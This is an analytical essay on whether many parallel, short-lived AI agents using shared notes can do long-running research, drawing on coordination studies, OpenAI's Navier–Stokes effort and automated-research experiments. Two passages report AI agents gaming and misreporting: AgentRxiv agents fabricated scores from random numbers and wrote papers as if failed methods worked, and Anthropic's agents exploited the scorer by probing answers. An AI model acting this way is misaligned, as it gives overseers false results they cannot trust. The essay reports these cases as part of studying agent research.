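Amdahl's law limits how much adding workers can raise output, while the λ rule sets no limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) considers the absence of a limit implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. He argues that only so many researchers can work usefully at once, and that raising this limit is itself a research problem.

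Both formulas describe a job of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, that extra workers can take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing one problem sooner. A laboratory with many separate research questions could therefore use far more agents than it could on any one question.

### When a team beats a single agent

The largest controlled comparison of agent teams comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

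- independent agents, whose answers a program joins together without comparing them;
- a centralised team, in which one agent divides the work and checks the results;
- a decentralised team, in which the agents debate with one another;
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct messages between the others.

The revised study covers 260 combinations of model, design and set of tasks. Teams and single agents had the same total budget, so the messages a team exchanged left it less for thinking. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for the best and worst teams. In the financial tasks, for example, the single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and the best team 63.1%, a relative increase of about 81%.

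| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

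On average, teams did about as well as single agents. The financial tasks divided naturally, with one agent reading news and regulations, another reading company filings and a third studying operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to craft the wall and two others to do unnecessary work, researching the recipe and checking the inventory, which every agent could already see.

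Kim and colleagues report that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how much more often the teams failed. Independent teams failed 63% of their tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Teams with a coordinator failed about as often as single agents. The coordinator helped mainly by catching omissions, such as an agent ignoring something it had already established.

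The study also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, the teams in the main comparison had at most four members, and the budget averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. In such short tasks, the benefits of dividing the work have little time to outweigh the effort of discussing it.

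Later work supports the finding that somebody should assign the tasks. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to five agents on sets of twenty small programming jobs. When the researchers assigned the jobs, the typical team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own jobs, the typical team was only 0.88 times as fast as a single agent, because the agents overwrote one another's files and started jobs before the ones they depended on. The median number of failed tests also rose from 4 to 19. One advantage of letting agents choose was that a quick agent could take over jobs a slow one hadn't reached. Lin had the same trouble with slow workers in his third design.

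With newer models, a team can help even when a single agent scores above the 45% threshold, if the team can spend more. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) asked agents to build whole programs, either alone or with permission to delegate to subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, a single agent passed about 70% to 80% of the tests. Subagents raised that share by 1 to 5 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

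On hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8.8 points from subagents, largely because a single agent stopped checking its program too early. Adding one sentence that told the single agent to study the original program's behaviour first recovered 6.7 of those points at a fraction of the cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol gained only 2.8 points from subagents, because it already worked longer before stopping.

Lyu and colleagues also compared fresh instances with one that stays. After a single agent had worked for 8 to 12 hours, they either continued its session, with compaction, or replaced it with a chain of fresh three-hour sessions. The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons, and they ended clearly ahead in one and close in the other five. In the clearest case, the old session spent an hour on the one open item in its notes and had passed no further tests six hours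 later. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a wider range of features, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

So a long session may make the agent perform worse on this kind of task, and Lin's periodic fresh starts make sense. But in both kinds of session, the agents had the program, its manual and a working original to compare against, so they could look up most of what they needed to know instead of remembering it.

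Coordination remains hard when two agents need to change the same code. For *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of requests that clashed unless somebody designed a joint solution. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied them in 62% of cases, while two agents working in parallel, each with one request, did so in 16%. Letting the two agents message each other closed only a small part of the gap. They usually wrote about the right things, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Agents that took turns on the code succeeded in around half of the cases. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) summarizes similar findings by saying that agents agree on where to edit but not on what to implement.

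### Whether copies are cheaper to coordinate than people

A defender of the argument for documentation can reply that these coordination problems come from human teams and need not apply to AI. Trammell himself makes a large part of this argument. He thinks switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, because copies share their weights and can also share code and experiment logs.

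Cursor's experience supports part of this reply. Lin tried five ways of organising the agents, and each change meant rewriting a program and its prompts. A company that reorganised hundreds of people so often would lose many of them. The reply also weakens half of Brooks's law, since an agent can learn a project by reading the files instead of taking up a colleague's time.

Fast reading reduces the other half of the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose every agent writes a 500-token update each hour and reads everyone else's. In a team of 20, each agent reads 9,500 tokens an hour, and the team's reading costs about $1.50 an hour at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens. In a team of 2,000, each agent reads about a million tokens an hour, which fills its context window, and the team's reading costs about $16,000 an hour.

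Cursor's tree of planners avoids this. If each planner reads updates from 20 subordinates, it reads 10,000 tokens an hour however large the organisation grows. But the planner at the top works from summaries of summaries, and repeated summarising caused most of the loss in Liu's chains when the strongest models played the hardest worlds. A large team therefore has to choose between reading too much and losing detail through repeated summarising.

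The similarity between copies also limits how much a larger team can add. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working alongside one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, written about the agents of early 2026, argues that one agent can be as good as one person at improving an algorithm, but that two agents are not as good as two people. Once agents have found the improvements within their reach, adding more agents helps little until a better model or better supporting software arrives. Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, though he says they are much less varied today.

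Like the microtask experiment, this evidence supports using many short-lived workers when a planner can divide a project into parts with clear boundaries and tests can check each part. It gives less support to replacing the planner. In Lin's teams, no agent took on the hard problems until some were made responsible for the whole project, and in Mediratta and colleagues' tests, two agents that each had half the information did far worse than one agent that had all of it.

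A research planner would also have to keep redividing the work as results came in, and one surprise could leave a hundred workers on tasks that no longer matter. Lin's tolerance for small errors would be more dangerous in research, because a compiler catches a mistyped name within a few commits, while a false result in an experiment log may mislead every later session that reads it.

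## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

A false result is less dangerous in mathematics than in an experiment log, because a computer can check a finished proof line by line. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents working at once to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. They found a proof in 88 hours. The agents had not spent years working on fluids and had only their training and the published literature. This is the most impressive example so far of many new instances doing what experienced specialists had not managed.

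### The problem and its solution

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a moving fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density, they read

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − νΔ*u* = *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and *f* any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Viscosity evens out differences in speed between neighbouring parts of the fluid. Mathematicians wanted to know whether it always does so fast enough to stop a smooth flow from "blowing up", which means that its speed somewhere grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems,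 offering a million dollars for each solution.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that such a flow can blow up. The company's 165-page paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026), gives the exact theorem. A fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it in a limited region for a limited time. The fluid's speed grows without limit as a fixed moment approaches, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

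This is hard because the force must be smooth. Anyone can choose a flow that blows up and use the left side of the equation to calculate the force it requires, but that force will usually become infinite too. OpenAI's agents had to find a flow in which the huge terms on the left cancel almost exactly.

Their flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes thinner and faster. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the vortex's core has a radius that shrinks like τ^½, a height that shrinks like τ^(½ − *h*), and a speed that grows like τ^(−½ − *h*), where *h* is a fixed number below 0.01. When τ falls to a hundredth of its value, the core becomes about ten times narrower, shorter and faster. Its volume falls about 1,000-fold and the square of its speed rises about 100-fold, so its kinetic energy falls about tenfold even though its speed grows towards infinity. In a ring around the core,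 the flow would still need an infinite force to sustain it. The proof avoids this by adding rapidly oscillating pulses, on ever finer scales, that carry momentum to where the flow lacks it.

### How OpenAI organised the work

The account OpenAI published gives the main steps:

1. On September 1, researchers started agents on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and those in the same group could send one another messages.
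2. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Versions A and B state that the fluid always stays smooth, while C and D state that it can break down.
3. Agents also tried easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can blow up even without an outside force.
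4. The researchers concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After some time, they used Codex to combine the most useful insights from each group into new prompts.
6. On September 5, a group that had received such prompts found the proof. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

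Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended. That is far less work than checking the proof.

Giving opposite versions of the problem to different groups is a good use of parallel instances. A specialist has to commit years of work to one answer, and Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Diego Córdoba as saying that ten years ago nobody believed Navier–Stokes could blow up. OpenAI could pursue both answers at once. A later proof implies that the groups working on A and B could not have succeeded, but they lost only a few days of computing.

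The researchers also chose well among problems. The agents produced 170 billion tokens on the problems other than Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI cut those attempts short and announced no solution to any of the other five Millennium problems. A company that can start on six famous problems and concentrate on whichever shows progress first has an easier task than a laboratory that needs the answer to one particular question.

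### What 10,000 agents amount to

The Navier–Stokes work produced about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If all of it came from the group of 10,000, each agent averaged 13 million tokens and 270 messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. The true per-agent averages are probably lower, because other groups also worked on the problem.

Thirteen million tokens would fill the context window of OpenAI's best public model about a dozen times. OpenAI has not published the internal model's window size or said how long any single agent ran. If the window was the usual size and the averages are roughly right, most agents either compacted their context many times or were replaced by fresh ones. In both cases, by the end an agent could no longer see most of what it or its predecessors had written. The agents still found the proof, which is encouraging for the documentation argument,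 although nobody outside OpenAI can tell what kind of notes they relied on.

No agent could have followed the whole project either. Even if messages averaged only 200 tokens, they would total 540 million tokens, enough to fill about 540 context windows. OpenAI hasn't said what determined which messages each agent read, or whether some agents directed others.

The effort was also larger than the 88 hours suggest. Epoch AI's figure for one person is 35 million tokens a year. At that rate, 130 billion tokens equal 3,700 years of one person's work, or 37 years for a field of 100 specialists. Much of the agents' text must have repeated what other agents wrote, so the comparison is a poor measure of how much thought the proof required. But it suggests the agents made up for missing experience partly by making a very large number of attempts.

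These attempts were affordable. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, or $650 per agent. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, called the process very expensive but said such costs tend to fall, according to the New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

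It is unclear how many of the agents the Navier–Stokes proof needed. The Euler proof took at most 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents for 50 hours), while 10,000 agents running for 88 hours would make 880,000, or 176 times as many. OpenAI did not report trying Navier–Stokes with 100 agents, or with one agent for longer, so it is unknown how much the extra agents helped after accounting for coordination overhead.

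### What passed from group to group

The Euler solution was close to an ideal handoff note, because a finished proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, and the reader can use its method without knowing which other methods failed first. An agent that moved over from another Millennium problem could therefore start with a worked example of a fluid blowing up.

Codex's task was harder because the groups' insights came from unfinished work. Like the agents in Liu's ordinary relay, Codex could have left out observations whose meaning was not yet clear. But it drew on the results of several groups at once, as Liu's informed writers drew on several lives, so it could identify when one group had the piece another lacked.

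It may also have helped that OpenAI let its groups pursue their own approaches before merging their insights. This preserved different ideas, much as slow learners did in March's simulation. If every agent had read the same summary from the first hour, all 10,000 might have pursued the same idea.

But OpenAI has not published the merged prompts or the results of groups that worked without them. The successful group had a merged prompt, which is strong evidence for merging only if comparable groups without one failed. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run, so the better model may have contributed as much to the proof as the combined insights did.

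People made the decisions that connected the groups. They chose the easier problems, recognised what the Euler result meant for Navier–Stokes, moved the agents and decided when to merge. These judgements about what to try next, made over four days, were a modest human contribution, but the agents did not work without them.

The researchers also began because of a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was wrong, but it suggested that current models could solve such problems, which made it reasonable to spend millions of dollars trying. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. A specialist normally needs long experience to sense that a problem has become solvable, but OpenAI got some of that information from the rumour.

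### Where the ideas came from

Specialists had already made a lot of progress on the problem. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a way for the Euler equations to blow up inside a cylinder, and similar computer methods came to dominate the field. Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, working with his adviser, Córdoba. They built a flow out of infinitely many layers that blow up together, though no layer does so alone. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but with a force that was not smooth.

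The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains the method in general terms in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The equation has the form *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *N*(*u*) is the entire left side. The method starts with a smooth flow *u*₁ and its force *f*₁, then adds a large correction *u*₂ that varies on a much finer scale, chosen so that *N*(*u*₁ + *u*₂) almost equals *N*(*u*₁). This makes the flow rougher while barely changing the force. Repeating the step indefinitely, on ever finer scales, can produce a flow that blows up under a force that stays smooth.

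Tao was describing work that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released hours before OpenAI's announcement. With much help from AI, they had extended the method to the Euler equations with a smooth force. Tao thought their variant would very likely work for Navier–Stokes too, and that someone could finish that work soon. Only three months earlier, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) had reported new results that seemed to favour a more human approach over AI.

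According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's effort also relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. OpenAI's paper does not name them in its section on previous work, but it credits other specialists with important techniques, such as following waves through a moving fluid and using oscillations to supply a missing stress.

How much the agents' work drew on Buckmaster and Alpöge's is disputed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questions whether OpenAI pursued a direction it had learned about from the pair's unpublished work, and whether drafts the pair had put into Codex played a part. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.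 Bubeck told reporters that the agents had solved Euler by totally different means, though their Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American.

Even on OpenAI's account, the agents replaced the specialists' years of experience by reading what specialists had published. This strongly supports the premise that written knowledge can be enough. But mathematical papers are unusually well suited to this purpose. Mathematicians write them for strangers, referees check them, and a theorem stays true regardless of who uses it or what happened to its author. Laboratory project notes rarely meet that standard. Mathematicians seldom publish their failed attempts, but the agents could repeat many of them because a failed line of argument uses only tokens.

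It also helped that one correct proof was enough, however many agents were wrong, and that Lean could confirm it at the end. In research without such a check, people would have to decide which of many confident reports to believe.

The main limitation of this evidence is that the whole effort lasted less than a week. Nobody had to recover the reason for a decision made a year earlier, or continue a line of work after everyone involved had moved on. The researchers who started the agents were still there when the proof arrived. The agents produced as much text as a very long project would, but they could not build up the months of project context that a long-tenured researcher holds.

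### A proof led by a specialist

Many mathematicians had wanted to know whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the outside force a controversial loophole in the wording of the prize problem. On November 20, 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that solutions can blow up without one.

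| | OpenAI, September | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Blowup with a smooth outside force | Blowup without an outside force |
| Who worked on it | About 10,000 agents, directed by OpenAI's researchers | Two mathematicians using AI models |
| Time | 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean version | About a year on related problems, then ten weeks |
| Length of the paper | About 165 pages | 79 pages |

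In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that the pair followed one of the paths experts had expected to work. They first numerically built an approximate solution in which the flow repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales as the blowup approaches. They then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

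Buckmaster knew this kind of argument well. In a July talk, he described how to use interval arithmetic to turn numerical solutions of fluid equations into proofs (abstract quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain the true value. If that range is 0.31 to 0.33, for example, a proof can use the fact that the value is below 0.4, even if the exact value is unknown.

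The pair's project relied on a specialist for continuity and on AI for much of the labour. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the pair used Claude throughout, that the Lean version runs to roughly 600,000 lines, and that Buckmaster called the write-up unpolished and heavily AI-assisted. Two people could not have written that much formal proof in ten weeks without AI.

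The comparison with OpenAI's agents doesn't clearly favour either arrangement. On Navier–Stokes, the specialist-led project reached the result that mathematicians wanted more, with far fewer people and probably far fewer agents. But it came later and could draw on newer models and on everything published in September. On the Euler equations, OpenAI's agents were first to prove blowup without a force, in about 50 hours. Buckmaster and Alpöge had by then proved it only with a force, and their unforced proof, with Matei Coiculescu, also appeared on November 20. Long experience was therefore not necessary for a result of this kind, at least once the literature had come so far.

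The specialists had a clearer advantage in explaining their results. In September, Buckmaster and Alpöge were still rewriting AI-generated proofs that had begun as what they called "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". Yet Buckmaster could convey the main ideas of one paper to Tao in a half-hour phone call. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, mathematicians were saying that OpenAI's solution told them little. OpenAI's paper does include a physical description of the vortex and an outline of the proof, so part of the difficulty may have been that mathematicians had not had time to study 165 dense pages.

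Tao thinks the main purpose of such work is understanding, and that the solution is only a proxy for it. His view matters for a longer project because whoever chooses the next problem needs to know why the last proof worked. Agents might be able to learn this from the proof itself, but OpenAI has not reported testing whether they can.

A proof can be complete without explaining its strategy. Also on November 20, Alpöge released an even larger proof, this one of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had generated it with an internal AI model, and it exists only as an enormous Lean file. A computer can verify every step, but mathematicians still have to work out the strategy behind them. Tao expects this to take some time and notes that they can at least ask the human author.

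## Agents doing AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's mathematical agents worked on a famous question, and a computer could check their proof. AI research inside a laboratory goes on for years, often produces noisy results, and requires someone to keep deciding what to try next. This work matters most to the argument for documentation. OpenAI has published figures on how much of it agents do, and two experiments have tested agents that share their findings on a research problem.

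### How much research OpenAI's agents do

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November.

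OpenAI measures the agents' work in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time by one agent. Before June 2026, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the November report put the figure at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or nearly two agents running around the clock for each researcher. Running time measures activity, so an agent that spends a night on a dead end counts as much as one that solves a problem in the same time.

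Success rates say more. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed a task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify past sessions by how long the task would have taken a person and whether the task succeeded. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which favours tasks with a clear result. The November figures come from an updated method. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned which tasks agents fail at and started doing those themselves, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

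Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. A written procedure can cover much of the monitoring, since the agent compares current measurements with known signs of trouble, while serving code has to fit into a large existing system. This resembles Ton and Huckman's finding that turnover did no harm in shops that enforced standard procedures. However, serving code may simply be harder to write, even for someone who knows the system well.

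Longer tasks needed more human help. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. They may have supplied a missing fact, corrected a mistake or changed the goal. Better documentation could have replaced only the first kind of help, and OpenAI's figures don't show how common that kind was.

One of OpenAI's less formal observations is more favourable to documentation. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main support channels also fell, and employees said that agents were excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal systems. Those systems are not public, so unless OpenAI trains its models on them, the agents must be finding the answers in its code, logs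 and documents. New employees would previously have had to ask an experienced colleague for those answers.

### From separate tasks to a whole project

If a task of four to eight hours were equivalent to two shorter tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would have completed 21% (0.46²) of the longer tasks in October. They completed 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and they completed 13%. Success rates therefore fall less with task length than this calculation predicts. One likely reason is that agents can do some kinds of work reliably and others hardly at all, as the gap between monitoring and serving code suggests. Another is that researchers may give agents a long task only when they expect them to succeed.

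This doesn't show that a series of agents could complete a project. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project consists of 40 three-hour tasks, each building on the last. At a success rate of 46%, agents would need about 87 attempts to complete all 40, assuming retries are as likely to succeed as first attempts. That is feasible as long as somebody notices every failure. But if 5% of the tasks that look successful contain an error nobody catches, the chance that all 40 are sound is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%.

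For the tasks counted in OpenAI's figures, the person who hands over a task knows why it is worth doing, describes it and decides what to do with the result. That person can carry the project context from one task to the next. The agents may leave useful notes for one another, but they can achieve a high success rate without them.

Missing context may partly explain why agents do worse in everyday work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time with figures from inside AI companies. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real research being much messier than the benchmarks. The estimates rely on METR's time horizon, whose tasks need little project context. However, real work is hard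 for other reasons too, and the benchmark-based estimates are partly extrapolated.

In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier agents. According to The Rundown AI, the trade would last three months. On a team of ten, that means preferring six people with agents to ten without them. By that estimate, the agents would replace the output of four colleagues, but the six who stayed would still keep the project context. The question was hypothetical, and respondents may have misjudged the agents' value, as the developers in the study Patel cited badly misjudged how much AI tools helped them.

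Adding agents also doesn't necessarily produce more research. Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that use of coding agents at OpenAI grew about tenfold after July, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. OpenAI had named computing power as one possible bottleneck in its September report. When computing power limits the number of experiments, adding instances can't increase that number, even if their notes are perfect, though they might prepare better experiments.

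### Automated laboratories that share papers

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) tested whether agents do better research when they can read earlier agents' work. The automated laboratory was a team of agents with roles such as doctoral student and software engineer. In each round, the team read earlier work, planned an experiment, wrote and ran the code, and produced a paper. The paper went to a shared server, also called AgentRxiv, where agents in later rounds could search for it. A round took 82 minutes on average and cost about $3.

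The laboratory had to find prompting techniques that would help GPT-4o mini, a small model, solve more of a set of 500 mathematics problems. The model initially solved 70.2% of them. Before each new experiment, the agents read five of the laboratory's own earlier papers and five from the public literature. The best technique in 40 papers raised the score to 78.2%.

When the agents could read only the public literature, their best score was 73.8%, with little progress after about ten papers. Access to earlier papers more than doubled the improvement, from 3.6 percentage points to 8.0. Chance inflates both figures, because each is the best of many results on the same 500 problems, but the effect should be similar for both. Three further runs by single laboratories averaged 77.4%, so the higher score was not a fluke of one run.

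The experiment is good evidence that written findings can accumulate across short rounds of work. The agents combined earlier techniques or improved on them without being told to. The best technique, which runs several lines of reasoning and compares how confident the model is in each, also raised the same model's scores on three other sets of questions by 2.5 to 7.7 points. Schmidgall and Moor found that the better ideas were mostly variations on known methods. They did not test a laboratory that remembered its earlier rounds in full, so the experiment shows how much papers help agents with no other memory, but not how much agents lose by relying on papers instead of experience.

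They also ran three laboratories at once, each of which could read the others' papers as soon as they appeared.

| | One laboratory | Three laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 40 | 120 |
| Papers before the score reached 76.2% | 23 | 7 |
| Best score | 78.2% | 79.8% |
| Running time | 50.6 hours | 42.4 to 64.0 hours |
| Cost | $92 | $280 |

The count of seven papers appears to be per laboratory, which would make about 21 in all. If so, the three laboratories needed about as much work as the single one to reach 76.2%, but roughly a third of the time. The later papers added much less. The three laboratories cost three times as much as the single one overall, but their final score was only 1.6 points higher, partly because they sometimes tested similar ideas before they could read about one another's results.

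A bigger problem was that some papers reported results that did not match the experiment. When code failed, the agents' repair tool sometimes deleted the part that carried out the method, or wrote code that printed plausible scores from random numbers. In one kind of failure, the plan relied on a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, but the model in use did not allow it. The agents removed the setting to clear the error, then wrote the paper as if the method had worked as planned. A later reader of such a paper would have no sign that the finding was false. Schmidgall and Moor reported scores only after people had checked the code and output by hand.

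Newer models make such errors too. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results in October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts a day later because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

### Nine copies of Claude on one problem

About a year after AgentRxiv, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave newer agents an open research problem and much more time. The problem, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, was how to train a capable model when its only teacher is a less capable one. People may face a similar problem in future, when they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

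The teacher and the student were both small public models. In the main task, they had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The researchers scored each training method by how much of the gap between teacher and student it closed:

score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on the correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% right scores 0.5.

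Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in an isolated workspace. They chose their own ideas and experiments, posted findings to a shared forum, and uploaded copies of their code to a common store. A server scored their results. The work took five days and 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, and the agents' best method scored 0.97. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

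The comparison favors the agents in several ways. They worked for 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour workdays, about seven times what the two people could have worked. The agents could invent new methods, while the people adjusted existing ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked, and sometimes picked whichever random starting point scored best. The people had spent only a week on this set of models and data, so the comparison isn't with a researcher who has years of project context.

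The researchers therefore tested the methods on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human-tuned score. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When the researchers adapted one of the agents' top ideas for Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's real training systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their simple adaptation was at fault, but also say that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

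At first the researchers on the project gave every agent the same starting point, and the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people. Progress was faster and the final score was higher when the researchers gave each agent a different direction, even a vague one such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data. March's simulation and Trammell's argument give reason to expect this lack of variety from copies, and a sentence or two of different instructions removed much of it.

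Wen and colleagues found that more detailed planning made the results worse. They had Claude write a large set of specific ideas in advance. Many sounded sensible but didn't work, and agents committed to them wasted effort they could have redirected after the first bad result. Agents also did worse when they followed a fixed sequence of steps than when they decided for themselves how to proceed. Agents without a fixed sequence would often test an idea using little compute before starting a full training run. Short-lived workers on a research problem may therefore need a general direction more than the narrow, ready-made tasks that suited Aghayi and LaToza's programmers.

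The team also compared three ways of sharing findings:

- a database that agents searched by keyword;
- a remote search tool that could take more complex requests;
- a full copy of all the findings in each agent's workspace.

The full copies worked best. Agents with the remote tool still mostly searched by keyword, while those with a local copy could browse and come across findings they would not have known to look for. This partly addresses the worry that nobody searches for a pattern they don't suspect. The comparison comes from development runs the team did not repeat at full scale, and nine agents produce far less to read in five days than a laboratory does in two years.

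Wen and colleagues do not report a run in which the agents shared nothing, or one in which a single agent worked for all 800 hours. So it is unclear how much of the success came from the forum and code store, and how much from having many attempts.

### Research with a score and research without one

Both experiments tested agents on research that a computer could score quickly. Schmidgall and Moor's agents had 500 problems with known answers, and each training run on Anthropic's problem took less than two hours. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success and says that most AI safety problems are much messier.

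Even with a score, the agents found ways to raise it without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the student model choose that answer instead of learning from the teacher model. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but new tricks appeared after each fix. Someone who understood the project's purpose had to recognise that these higher scores were not progress.

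Anthropic concludes that if agents can run experiments very cheaply, the number of attempts might make up for poor research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work. Wen and colleagues ask whether taste is necessary at all if a varied set of attempts does as well. The results on their problem somewhat support this idea, because the agents succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

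The argument depends on how long each idea takes to test. Testing 100 ideas at two hours each takes 200 hours of computing. If each idea needed a week-long run on the same computers, testing all 100 would take almost two years, so somebody would have to choose which few to test. Small tests can help with that choice, but an idea can do very well on small models and add nothing to a large one, as happened in the failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4.

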